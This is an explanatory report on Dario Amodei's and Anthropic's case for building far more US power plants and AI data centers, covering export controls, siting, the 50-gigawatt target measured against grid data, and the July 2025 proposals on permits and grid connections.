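# Dario Amodei on energy, data centers and building AI computing capacity in the United States

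## Why Amodei ties computing power to national security

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a cofounder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. A physicist by training, he worked at Google Brain and then became vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. He and his future cofounders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Since early 2025 he has argued that the United States must build far more power plants and data centers to stay ahead of China in AI. He makes this case in essays, talks and interviews, and Anthropic makes it in submissions to the government, sometimes with a different emphasis.

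AI companies train a model by running huge amounts of data through many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users. Compute is the capacity to do both, which in practice means chips in data centers. Training needs much of its compute in a few places because the chips must constantly exchange results, while companies can spread inference over many sites. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip of early 2025, draws up to 700 watts, so a million of them need up to 0.7 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, not counting cooling and networking. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. In a March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) projected that training a single leading model would take about 5 GW by 2027 and proposed a national target of 50 GW of new power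 for AI by that year.

By then Amodei's argument had five steps:

1. At any level of efficiency more compute gives a better model, so cheaper training leads companies to spend more on it.
2. The country that leads in AI gains military and economic dominance.
3. Democracies should therefore lead.
4. To keep the lead, the United States should deny China advanced chips and supply the power to run its own.
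5. The data centers should stand in the United States or allied countries, because a host with divided loyalties could seize them.

### Why cheaper training raises spending

The first step in Amodei's argument rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as companies put more compute and data into training them. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives a hypothetical example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If engineers then doubled efficiency, the 40% model would cost $5 million. Amodei claims that companies would spend the savings on training a smarter model, because it would be worth so much more than the money saved. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in March 2025, he estimated that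 the cost of a given level of intelligence falls by about 4x a year while spending grows by about 10x. If both figures are right, the effective scale of training grows about 40x a year.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had seemed to refute this argument. Around the turn of 2025 it released two models, V3 and then R1, that came close to leading American models on some tasks. The company said V3 cost about $6 million to train. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, and many people concluded that AI would need fewer chips than investors had expected.

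Amodei replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's comparable model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and was 9 to 12 months old. He expected a year of ordinary progress to make such a model about four times cheaper. He estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was also weaker by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American companies had. The $6 million covered one model but not the research behind it, which cost far more. He was worried because a Chinese company could now match the engineering of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

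These numbers come from a competitor, and some are uncertain. In the essay the fourfold figure is a guess (his team's published estimate from 2020, for better algorithms alone, was 1.68x a year), and he withheld Sonnet's exact cost. But his argument holds even if the numbers are somewhat wrong, as long as another tenfold increase in spending produces a noticeably better model and someone will pay for it. At the Council on Foreign Relations he named three things that could break the trend: a war that cut off the supply of chips, a stock market fall that left the companies short of capital, and the new "reasoning" training proving narrower than it looked. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. A year later he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), that raw compute still came first on his list of what improves models.

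New chips do more work per watt, so demand for power grows more slowly than effective compute. Higher spending still raises demand for power, but only because companies add chips faster than the chips become more efficient.

### What the leader gains

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. He describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Early in 2025 he asked Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, to imagine ten million such geniuses arriving at once. He said they would speed up science and the economy, but could also steer swarms of drones and analyze intelligence. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal op-ed he wrote with Matt Pottinger, he called AI probably "the most powerful and strategic technology in history". He said at the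 Council that whoever dominates AI will have "military and economic dominance everywhere". According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

Amodei makes this argument most carefully in his DeepSeek essay. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips too, both it and the United States would have such AI. Amodei doubted that this parity would last, because China could put more of its talent and capital into military uses, backed by a larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time. They might then make that lead last, because AI can help build better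 AI.

That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Three months earlier, Amodei had written in a footnote that AI-built AI would matter less than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would come to limit its effects. He also told Schneider that two years was the largest lead he thought feasible, which could be very valuable but falls short of dominance everywhere.

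The footnote is from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the essay, he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself, and some reason to fear the opposite, because it could improve propaganda and surveillance. His "current guess" at a remedy was an "entente strategy", a term from a then-forthcoming paper by the research institute RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer the benefits of AI to any country that backed the coalition (the carrot). Eventually, even its rivals would be better off accepting the bargain than competing. China could also receive some of these benefits. Amodei told Schneider that American companies could rent their models to Chinese users for drug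 development or energy production and refuse requests for weapons work.

### Chips first, then power

Amodei named chips and chip-making equipment as the resources to control. He did not mention electricity in that passage or anywhere in the DeepSeek essay. His plan relies mainly on export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. He argued that they work by limiting quantity, since smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. DeepSeek's reported stock included H100s, which the rules had always barred; H800s, which China could buy until October 2023; and H20s, which were still legal and which he wanted to ban. If the controls had failed, Amodei argued, DeepSeek would have owned only H100s. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the rules. DeepSeek's 50,000 chips may have been enough to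 come close to the frontier, but Amodei argued that the controls were not designed to stop a purchase of that size and that the next models would need millions.

An advantage in chips is of little use to a country without the electricity to run them, though Amodei ranks energy below export controls. When he described Anthropic's plan at the Council, he listed export controls first among three security measures and called them the most important policy for American national security in any field. He listed energy second among three "opportunity" measures, after the use of AI in areas such as health care. Anthropic likewise placed energy under the heading of prosperity, but defended the proposal partly on security grounds. When Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December, the one point he asked senators to remember was about access to advanced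 chips.

The controls have since loosened. In January 2026 the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reports that Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If China can buy the chips, any American lead will depend more on building faster, the part of the plan that he ranked lower.

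### Where the data centers stand

Amodei argued for building the data centers in the United States rather than abroad because a host country might prove disloyal. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that countries with divided loyalties "could literally just abscond with a datacenter" and side with China. Anthropic warned in its submission that some authoritarian governments were already courting American AI companies with cheap and plentiful energy. A company that moved there might lose its models to theft, or face disruption and coercion by its host. The theft risk applies to running a model as well as training it, since running a model requires a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces, on site.

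This is a good argument against unreliable hosts, but it doesn't favor Texas over Canada. Amodei did not claim that it did, since he referred to "the U.S. or its allies". In the same talk he went further and defended the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. He defended it partly because countries in the middle tier could host very large numbers of American chips if the operators gave security guarantees. Anthropic took a narrower position in its submission, which treated the relocation of American developers overseas as a loss in itself.

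A loyal ally may also be a poor place for a data center if it is within range of an enemy's missiles. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Bahrain had changed sides in 2026, but Iran bombed Amazon data centers in both countries in response to the US-Israeli war against it, as Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) recounts.

Amodei had by then also faced a test of his principle in the Gulf. In 2024 Anthropic had turned down Saudi money on national security grounds. In May 2025 the United States agreed to a 5 GW data center campus in the Emirates, led by the state-backed company G42, with a quota that SemiAnalysis put at 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Two months later, Amodei told his staff in a Slack message, which leaked, that Anthropic would seek investment from the region. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to 20 July. He wrote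 that the Middle East easily had $100 billion or more of capital, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He admitted that the decision would enrich "dictators".

According to Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, Amodei wanted any Gulf investment to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that investors gained no leverage over the company. He still called it dangerous to hand key AI hardware to authoritarian governments. *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of "Ethical AI" Startup Anthropic* (Tangermann), which relies on WIRED's account of the memo, adds that he was happy to sell to customers in the region "as long as we don't build data centers there" and as long as the company enforced its usage policy.

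The distinction between shareholders and hosts fits his remark at the Council, since only a host can seize the chips. But Amodei also saw that the distinction might not hold. The prospect of money in later rounds could give investors "some soft power", he wrote, and the largest sums might be hard to get "without agreeing to some of these other things". The separation therefore depends on Anthropic's willingness to refuse demands from investors whose money it expects to need again.

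### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that talking about a race produces one. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024), a physicist at MIT, argued that if the West pursues the entente, China is virtually certain to race as well, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark expects companies to learn to build human-level AI before anyone learns to control it, so both sides would lose as soon as either finished. He proposes that each country adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, press ahead with AI tools that people can control, and hold back AI that they can't.

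Amodei shares the worry about racing but draws the opposite conclusion. If the two countries are about even, he told Schneider, neither can risk slowing down. If the United States is two years ahead, it can use perhaps six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. He granted that this might be futile. He and Tegmark disagree largely about whether months of extra care would be enough, and Tegmark, who saw no workable plan for control, has no reason to think so. Amodei also said that a country can widen its lead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, and that the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. His reasoning therefore supports holding a rival back more than it supports building new power plants, which is a form of acceleration. His 2026 essays on pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, return to the conflict between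 speed and care.

Current Affairs called Amodei's view of good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, given what the American government does with its power. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice as one between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. Amodei says that he objects to a form of government, not to a people, and that he would think differently if China had liberalized. In his January 2026 essay, he conceded part of the critics' point. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, partly because they control large data centers. If so, building more data centers in the United States increases the risk from AI companies there, even as it reduces the risk from authoritarian governments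 abroad.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in these policies, because export controls hold back its Chinese rivals and plentiful power makes its main input cheaper. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition. In a statement that Anthropic published under Amodei's name, he attributed its policy positions to its mission as a public benefit corporation and to a wish to maintain America's lead. Actions that go against the company's commercial interest are better evidence of its motives than such statements. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, before ChatGPT came out, and it has forgone data centers in the Gulf, which Amodei told his staff left it at a significant disadvantage. Its decision to take Gulf money, however, is evidence of a financial motive.

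Finally, Nvidia has argued that every chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Amodei largely accepts this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the controls might well stimulate Chinese chipmaking, but that Huawei was about four years behind and would need ten or twenty years to catch up. He told Schneider that the period that matters runs from 2026 to 2030 at the latest, and that 10 to 15 years is "almost irrelevant" on that scale. His reply depends on this timetable, because if the decisive years come later than he expects, the controls will have helped Chinese chipmakers catch up.

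## The call for 50 gigawatts by 2027 and how it has held up

In a submission to the White House dated 6 March 2025, Anthropic called for 50 additional gigawatts (GW) of power dedicated to the AI industry by 2027. It expected that training a single leading model would require 5 GW by then. Because several American companies would be training such models, it reasoned that the country would need tens of additional gigawatts within three years, and substantially more to run the finished models. Anthropic warned that without this power, developers that stayed in the United States might have to postpone important research.

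It asked the federal government to do five things:

1. Speed up permits by accelerating reviews, enforcing deadlines and getting agencies to coordinate.
2. Approve transmission lines faster, so that new power plants can reach new data centers.
3. Work with state and local governments to lighten their own permitting rules.
4. Consider putting existing federal money into strategic energy projects.
5. Explore the use of federal property for sites that combine power plants and data centers.

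Anthropic did not say which kinds of power plant should supply the electricity, and it said nothing about money beyond its fourth request. It evidently assumed that companies would build once the government let them. According to Anthropic's summary, the other five parts of the submission covered testing models for national security risks, export controls, security at AI labs, the government's use of AI, and AI's effects on the economy.

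### Amodei's comparison with the grid

Amodei was more tentative in person. At the Council on Foreign Relations that month, he said the industry probably needed "maybe fifty gigawatts of additional energy by 2027". He said this was about as much as the whole US grid had added in 2024, and about half of what it would add over the following two years.

Amodei had the 2024 figure right. The US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Solar, battery storage to lead new U.S. generating capacity additions in 2025* (2025) puts 2024 additions at 48.6 GW. According to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), developers added 53 GW in 2025 and planned 86 GW for 2026. Developers usually build less than they plan. They had planned 62.8 GW for 2024, according to EIA's *Solar and battery storage to make up 81%* (2024), and the agency had expected 63 GW for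 2025. If they fall short by similar proportions in 2026, they will add about 70 GW, bringing the total for 2025 and 2026 to between 120 and 125 GW. Fifty gigawatts would be about 40% of that, slightly less than the half Amodei expected.

The comparison is also misleading because a gigawatt of capacity is the most that a plant can supply at one moment, and most of the new plants supply that much for only part of the day. Utility Dive (2025) reported that solar made up 61% of the 2024 additions. In 2025 developers added 27.2 GW of solar and 15 GW of batteries. An American solar farm averages roughly a quarter of its rated output over a year, and batteries generate nothing, although the EIA counts them as capacity. Even if every other plant built in 2025 had run without a break, that year's additions would have averaged less than 18 GW. AI data centers run day and night, so a steady supply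 of 50 GW would take nearly three years of such additions rather than one.

The mix hasn't changed much since. Canary Media reports that solar, storage and wind made up 90% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026. Developers planned only 6.3 GW of new gas plants for the year. Many existing plants could also generate more power, because they stand idle part of the time.

### A later date and a smaller number

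By July 2025 Anthropic had become more cautious. In *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy report mostly about permits, power lines and grid connections, the company expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, but only if the United States cleared the obstacles to construction. It estimated that the whole American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

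The deadline had moved back a year, and the forecast for a training run in 2027 had fallen by 60%. Anthropic had also dropped the word "additional". In March it wanted 50 GW on top of what AI companies already used, while in July the 50 GW included existing use. Because the July call was for "at least" 50 GW, it still allowed for the higher figure, but the new minimum was easier to meet. Anthropic presented the July numbers without mentioning the March ones.

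### Where 50 gigawatts comes from

Adding up developers' power needs is one way to reach the 50 GW figure. Anthropic expected "a handful" of American companies to want about 5 GW each for their most advanced training runs in 2028 and put the total at 20 to 25 GW, which implies four or five companies. It added that many experts expected inference to use at least as much power as training. Doubling the training figure gives 40 to 50 GW, so the total reaches 50 GW only if there are five companies or if inference uses more power than training.

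An even split is plausible. When Amodei described the economics of an AI company to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he assumed half for training and half for inference as a simplification, and said the real share would vary. The number of companies is more doubtful. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the same host in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) that about a third of the compute coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two outbid everyone else, fewer than four companies may be training at the largest scale, but each could use far more than 5 GW, so Anthropic's total could still be right.

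Anthropic also worked downward from outside forecasts, which differ in what they count:

| Forecast for 2028 | Gigawatts | Area | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric, 2023 | 14–19 | World | AI data centers |
| SemiAnalysis, March 2024 | 80, of which 56 in the US | World | AI chips, servers and networking, without cooling |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, December 2024 | 74–132 | United States | All data centers, most of the power being for AI |
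| RAND, 2025 | 117 | World | AI data centers |

The United States accounted for almost half of the world's data center power use, and Anthropic concluded that the country had to be ready to run at least 50 GW for AI. Half of RAND's global figure would be just under 59 GW. SemiAnalysis's figure of 56 GW for the United States excludes cooling and other building systems, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, estimates add 20 to 50% to a site's power needs. Including them would raise the figure to between 67 and 84 GW. Fifty gigawatts was therefore near the bottom of what the newer forecasts implied.

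These forecasts are weaker evidence that the country *needs* the power. RAND, for example, extrapolated from trends in chip production. Such a trend indicates how much equipment companies will install if nothing stops them, which may be more or less than the United States needs to stay ahead of China.

Running for all 8,760 hours of a year, 50 GW would use 438 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. US power demand in the first half of 2026 was 2,079 TWh, according to EIA data cited by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026). At that rate, 438 TWh is a little over a tenth of US generation, and more than half of what the country's nuclear plants produce. Data centers of every kind now use 7% of the country's power, according to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*, so 50 GW of AI at full load would use about one and a half times as much as all of them do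 today. Data centers seldom run at full load all year, and at 80% the 50 GW would use about 350 TWh.

### China's 400 gigawatts

In the July report, Anthropic wrote that China had brought over 400 GW of new generating capacity online in 2024 and the United States about a tenth as much, not counting storage. It gave no breakdown by energy type, although the source it cited was about a record year for solar and wind. Chinese official statistics show about 277 GW of new solar and 80 GW of new wind for that year. Most of the rest was coal, gas and hydropower.

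A Chinese solar farm averages perhaps 15% of its rated output over a year, and a wind farm about 25%. At those rates, the 357 GW of solar and wind would deliver about as much energy as 60 GW of plants running nonstop, so the headline figure greatly exaggerates the energy China gained. The US capacity figure also exaggerates the energy gained, because about three-quarters of new US capacity, excluding batteries, was solar. China's lead of roughly ten to one doesn't shrink much when both countries' capacity is converted to energy.

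But very little of that energy goes to AI. China's new plants supply a whole industrial economy, and its AI companies are short of chips. China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centers in operation or under construction in July 2026 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The energy comparison is good evidence that China can build power plants quickly, and that speed will matter more for AI if looser export controls let China buy enough chips.

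### How the forecast has held up

Nobody publishes an exact count of American AI capacity, but several estimates together give a rough one. Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power at once. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else in the building. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the industry was building "10-15 gigawatts" that year. He didn't name a country, but he most likely meant the whole world. Adding the two gives 40 to 45 GW worldwide at the end of 2026.

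Epoch AI's survey of individual sites points to a similar total. The 99 data centers it follows have 15.7 GW of capacity for computing equipment, or about 19 to 24 GW with cooling and other overhead. In September, when it followed 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI compute. If the 99 sites hold about the same share, worldwide capacity is 43 to 54 GW, or somewhat less if the added sites raised that share. Epoch AI (2026) cautions that about one in five of its estimates for single sites is off by more than a factor of 1.4, and that capacity is not the same as use.

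The American share is probably between a half and two-thirds. The lower figure is roughly the country's share of all data center power use. The higher one comes from a scenario based on chip sales in BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), where 207 of 325 GW go to the United States. The country would then have between 20 and 30 GW of AI capacity operating at the end of 2026.

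This is far below the March 2025 target of 50 GW of new capacity. "By 2027" could mean the start of that year, as Amodei's remark about the next two years suggests, and the United States will then miss the target by a wide margin. If it means the end of the year, the country would still have to add more than 20 GW in twelve months just to reach a total of 50 GW, including capacity that existed before the target was set. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year, so much of the rest would need power generated at the data centers themselves.

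The July version is more likely to prove right. Amodei, who said he was doing the math in his head, expected the industry's construction to roughly triple every year, reaching 30 to 40 GW in 2027, perhaps 100 GW in 2028 and around 300 GW in 2029. With the same American share, the United States would have about 35 to 55 GW at the end of 2027 and pass 50 GW during 2028 at the latest.

Spending figures support Amodei's estimate for 2026 better than his estimates for later years. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the cost of a 1 GW AI campus at about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He also reports that five of the largest builders (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) would together invest more than $800 billion in 2026. That would pay for nearly 20 GW of AI campuses, but some of the money goes elsewhere, so 10 to 15 GW is a reasonable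 figure. Dylan Patel expects the industry to invest more than $2 trillion in 2028, which would buy about 50 GW at the same price, half of what Amodei projected. Amodei's 300 GW for 2029 is nearly as much as BloombergNEF's chip scenario adds worldwide from 2023 to 2033, and BloombergNEF offers that scenario as an upper bound.

BloombergNEF's main forecast is for 118 GW of American data centers of all kinds by 2030, with AI taking more than half. If AI's share is only slightly more than half, it will reach 50 GW closer to 2029 than to 2028. But BloombergNEF had raised its 2030 figure by 52% in seven months. The 2023 forecast of 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028 was also too low, as the industry had passed that range by the end of 2025. Anthropic's date was too early, but it was much closer on scale than the 2023 forecast.

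Anthropic's March figure for a single training run was further off. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page lists 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 at Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project. The project should exceed 9 GW by 2029 across seven American sites, an average of about 1.3 GW each. Abilene has since grown to the equivalent of about a million H100s and is still among the largest AI data centers in the world. That many H100s would draw up to 0.7 GW on their own, and newer chips do the same work with less power. A 2 GW run in 2027 would therefore need much more power than today's biggest sites use, and a 5 GW run would almost certainly require a company to train one model across several sites. Anthropic's March wording, "networked computing clusters", allowed for that, but in July it wrote of a single 5 GW data center.

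Anthropic had also claimed that the United States would need tens of additional gigawatts to keep its competitive edge. So far the country has kept its lead in compute with much less capacity than the target. Most of the largest AI data centers are American, and Dylan Patel, in the conversation with him, estimates that China has less than 10% of new compute, though he adds that Chinese labs need less. The lead is due at least as much to China's shortage of chips as to American power plants, which fits the order in which Amodei ranked the two policies.

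## The July 2025 plan for permits, power lines and grid connections

On 15 July 2025 Amodei joined President Trump at the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit in Pittsburgh. About 50 chief executives attended, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Energy and Innovation Summit Brings Government and Industry Leadership to CMU*. Companies announced more than $90 billion of investment in energy and AI in the state that day, according to Route Fifty's *‘This is a competition we have to win’* (2025).

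According to Anthropic's paraphrase, Amodei said that the country needs abundant, reliable energy and a modern grid to keep its lead, and that both parties should commit to building them. In a later statement under his own name, he added only that he and Trump had "a good conversation" about American leadership in AI. Anthropic also gave Carnegie Mellon $2 million, half for research on using AI to manage power grids and half for picoCTF, which teaches cybersecurity to school students.

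Anthropic made detailed proposals in *Build AI in America*, arguing that the executive branch could remove obstacles to building the largest AI sites without new powers from Congress.

### Why approvals had to clear by 2026

Anthropic worked backward from 2028, when it expected a shortage of infrastructure to start holding back American AI. A data center for training the most advanced models takes 18 to 24 months to build. Developers generally need land use permits, environmental permits and power line approvals before they start construction, so a site that opens in early 2028 needs them by about the middle of 2026. Only the grid connection can come during construction.

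The usual pace was much slower. Federal environmental reviews and local zoning could each take years, and new transmission lines had taken more than ten years on average since 2005. Utilities needed four to six years to connect a new power plant, and American makers of transformers and circuit breakers took about three years to deliver. In China, construction permits typically took three to six months. Anthropic attributed this partly to laxer standards and to officials who skirt environmental reviews, and it did not recommend copying either.

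A developer can pursue most approvals at the same time, but the site can't open until the slowest one comes through. Faster permits help little if the site still waits five years for power, so Anthropic made proposals for every stage.

### Federal land and environmental review

Anthropic's main proposal was to let developers lease land from the Departments of Defense and Energy. Anthropic preferred western sites close to land where the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) can lease space for power plants. Building on federal land avoids state and local zoning but brings a project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, including leases. Anthropic thought this was worthwhile because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has few ways to speed up a county zoning board's. Developers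 could still choose private land.

Agencies can shorten a NEPA review by doing part of it in advance. In a "programmatic" review, an agency studies the general effects of data centers before anyone has picked a site. Once a developer proposes a site, the agency reuses those findings and, at most, studies the effects specific to that site. BLM had already done this for solar farms on more than 30 million acres. A categorical exclusion saves more time because it waives further review for a type of project that normally does little harm. Anthropic also asked for faster reviews on national security grounds, and for geothermal plants to need one review instead of two.

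The drawback is that an agency can't learn from a general study how much water a particular aquifer holds. The more it relies on the advance review, the more likely it is to miss a local problem.

### Power lines and grid connections

The United States built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014. New lines normally need approval from state regulators, even when they cross state borders. Anthropic suggested two ways to build lines of a few dozen miles without that approval. A line that stays on federal land doesn't need it. Elsewhere, the Department of Energy can become a partner in the line under Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Congress did not waive the department's sovereign immunity in that law, so the department's reading is that state regulators have no jurisdiction over such a project. Section 1222 covers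 only the territory of two federal power agencies, the Western and Southwestern Power Administrations, but a 2021 infrastructure law gives the department similar powers.

The Energy Department set out its legal reading of Section 1222 in 2016 to support a line of about 700 miles from Oklahoma to Tennessee. Politicians in Arkansas fought the project, and the department ended the partnership in 2018 before construction began. Anthropic argued that the lines it proposed should meet less resistance because they would be far shorter and stay within one state. It added that federal approval could help put the cost on the developer instead of on utility customers.

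Anthropic wanted grid connections to take two to three years instead of four to six. An application waits in a queue, the utility tests whether the grid can handle the added demand, and then crews build any upgrades needed. Utilities could test projects in batches, automate the tests, auction places in the queue or give priority to projects critical to national security. They could also connect large users sooner if those users agree to cut demand on peak days. Utilities size the grid for the few hours of highest demand, so a data center that draws less power from the grid during those hours needs fewer upgrades. Its owner would have to leave chips idle during those hours or use batteries and generators to keep them running.

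A site could skip the queue by generating all its own power, but Anthropic doubted that a developer could put 5 GW of power plants next to one data center by 2028. The largest American nuclear stations reach only about 4 to 4.5 GW.

As a last resort, the government could force a utility to connect a site. The Defense Production Act lets the president put orders needed for national defense ahead of other customers' orders, and Anthropic argued that a grid connection counts as a service under the law. Anthropic proposed limiting this to leading training sites that had no other way to get connected. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections in an emergency, which can include a sudden rise in demand. The secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days, which makes it a weak basis for building a site that costs tens of billions of dollars.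 Neither law increases the supply of transformers or engineers, so connecting one site sooner delays another customer.

### One 5 GW site, step by step

Suppose a company wants to build a 5 GW training site on Energy Department land in the West. Anthropic set target dates for each part of such a project, and stressed that they were not forecasts:

| Part of the project | Main approvals | Construction finished |
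|---|---|---|
| Data center | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Solar farms and batteries | June 2026 | January 2028 |
| Power line | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Gas plant | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Geothermal plant | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |

By December 2025 the department would have chosen the site and the company, and BLM would have leased land nearby for solar farms. The department would also have started its advance review of data centers, leaving only local questions to settle by June 2026. Crews would then build the data center, the solar farms and a short power line at the same time.

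The grid connection is the hardest part to fit into the schedule. If the company applied at the end of 2025, the process would end between late 2027 and late 2028 if it took two to three years, or between late 2029 and late 2031 if it took the usual four to six. Solar power could hardly replace the grid during the wait. At the average output of American solar farms, running 5 GW around the clock would take roughly 20 GW of panels, nearly three-quarters of what the country added in 2025, plus batteries for the night. Even on Anthropic's schedule, the site would probably open at partial capacity.

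The schedule also assumes no serious equipment delays. A transformer ordered from an American factory at the end of 2025 would arrive around the end of 2028, based on the delivery time Anthropic gave.

Anthropic wanted developers to choose their own power sources. It thought solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical for the first sites, and it estimated the country's conventional geothermal potential at roughly 40 GW, mostly on BLM land in the West. It also supported faster permits for gas and nuclear plants, but considered new nuclear plants impractical for 2028. Gas had no time advantage either, since the late 2028 target doesn't include the wait for turbines.

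For the data centers that handle inference, Anthropic asked for public money as well as faster permits. The government would guarantee loans to makers of transformers and circuit breakers, who hesitated to expand because AI's demand for power might fade. It would also promise to buy this equipment for a national reserve whenever prices fell below a set level. Both measures would shift part of the risk of an AI slump from manufacturers to taxpayers.

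### The White House plan and the dispute over chips

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Like Anthropic, it proposed categorical exclusions for data centers, the use of federal land for data centers and their power plants, and possibly a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. The plan gave priority to power plants that can run on demand and promoted geothermal and nuclear power, but it did not promote the solar farms that Anthropic expected to help supply the first sites.

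Anthropic praised the sections on permitting and said that many recommendations reflected its March submission. It objected to the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China again. Anthropic conceded that Huawei's chips had more raw computing power than the H20 but said that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory, and it limits inference. The White House had endorsed denying advanced compute to adversaries, so Anthropic could present its objection as a defense of the administration's policy. Anthropic also wanted the government to require AI companies to report publicly on safety testing.

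### What the government has done since

The government acted first on federal land. On the day of the Action Plan, Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for data centers. The Department of Energy then named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. According to Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*, the department picked them from 16 candidates after asking companies for information in April. The department was therefore working on the idea before Anthropic published its July report.

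Progress has been slower than Anthropic's schedule, which called for the government to choose developers by December 2025. The department asked for proposals for three of the sites in September 2025 (Nuclear News, *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers*, 2025). But NNSA, the department's nuclear security agency, chose the contractor Amentum only in July 2026, to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a 1 GW data center with its own power supply (NNSA, 2026).

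That same month, the department chose the investment firm Brookfield for a $100 billion complex at Paducah with its own gas plant and batteries, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026), an Associated Press story. At about $41 billion per gigawatt, that would buy a little over 2 GW. The department had announced a similar project in Ohio in March. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department is not accepting the private proposals it had asked for at Oak Ridge.

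If construction at Savannah River or Paducah began in January 2027 and took 18 to 24 months, the first buildings would open in the second half of 2028, less than a year behind Anthropic's target. But neither project looks close to 5 GW, and neither follows Anthropic's model of a western site with solar farms on neighboring federal land.

Grid connections have changed less. On 23 October 2025 the Department of Energy told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to write rules for connecting large users, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026) explains. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. It asked them to consider new kinds of service for large users that can cut their demand, much as Anthropic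 had suggested, and to stop costs from shifting to other customers.

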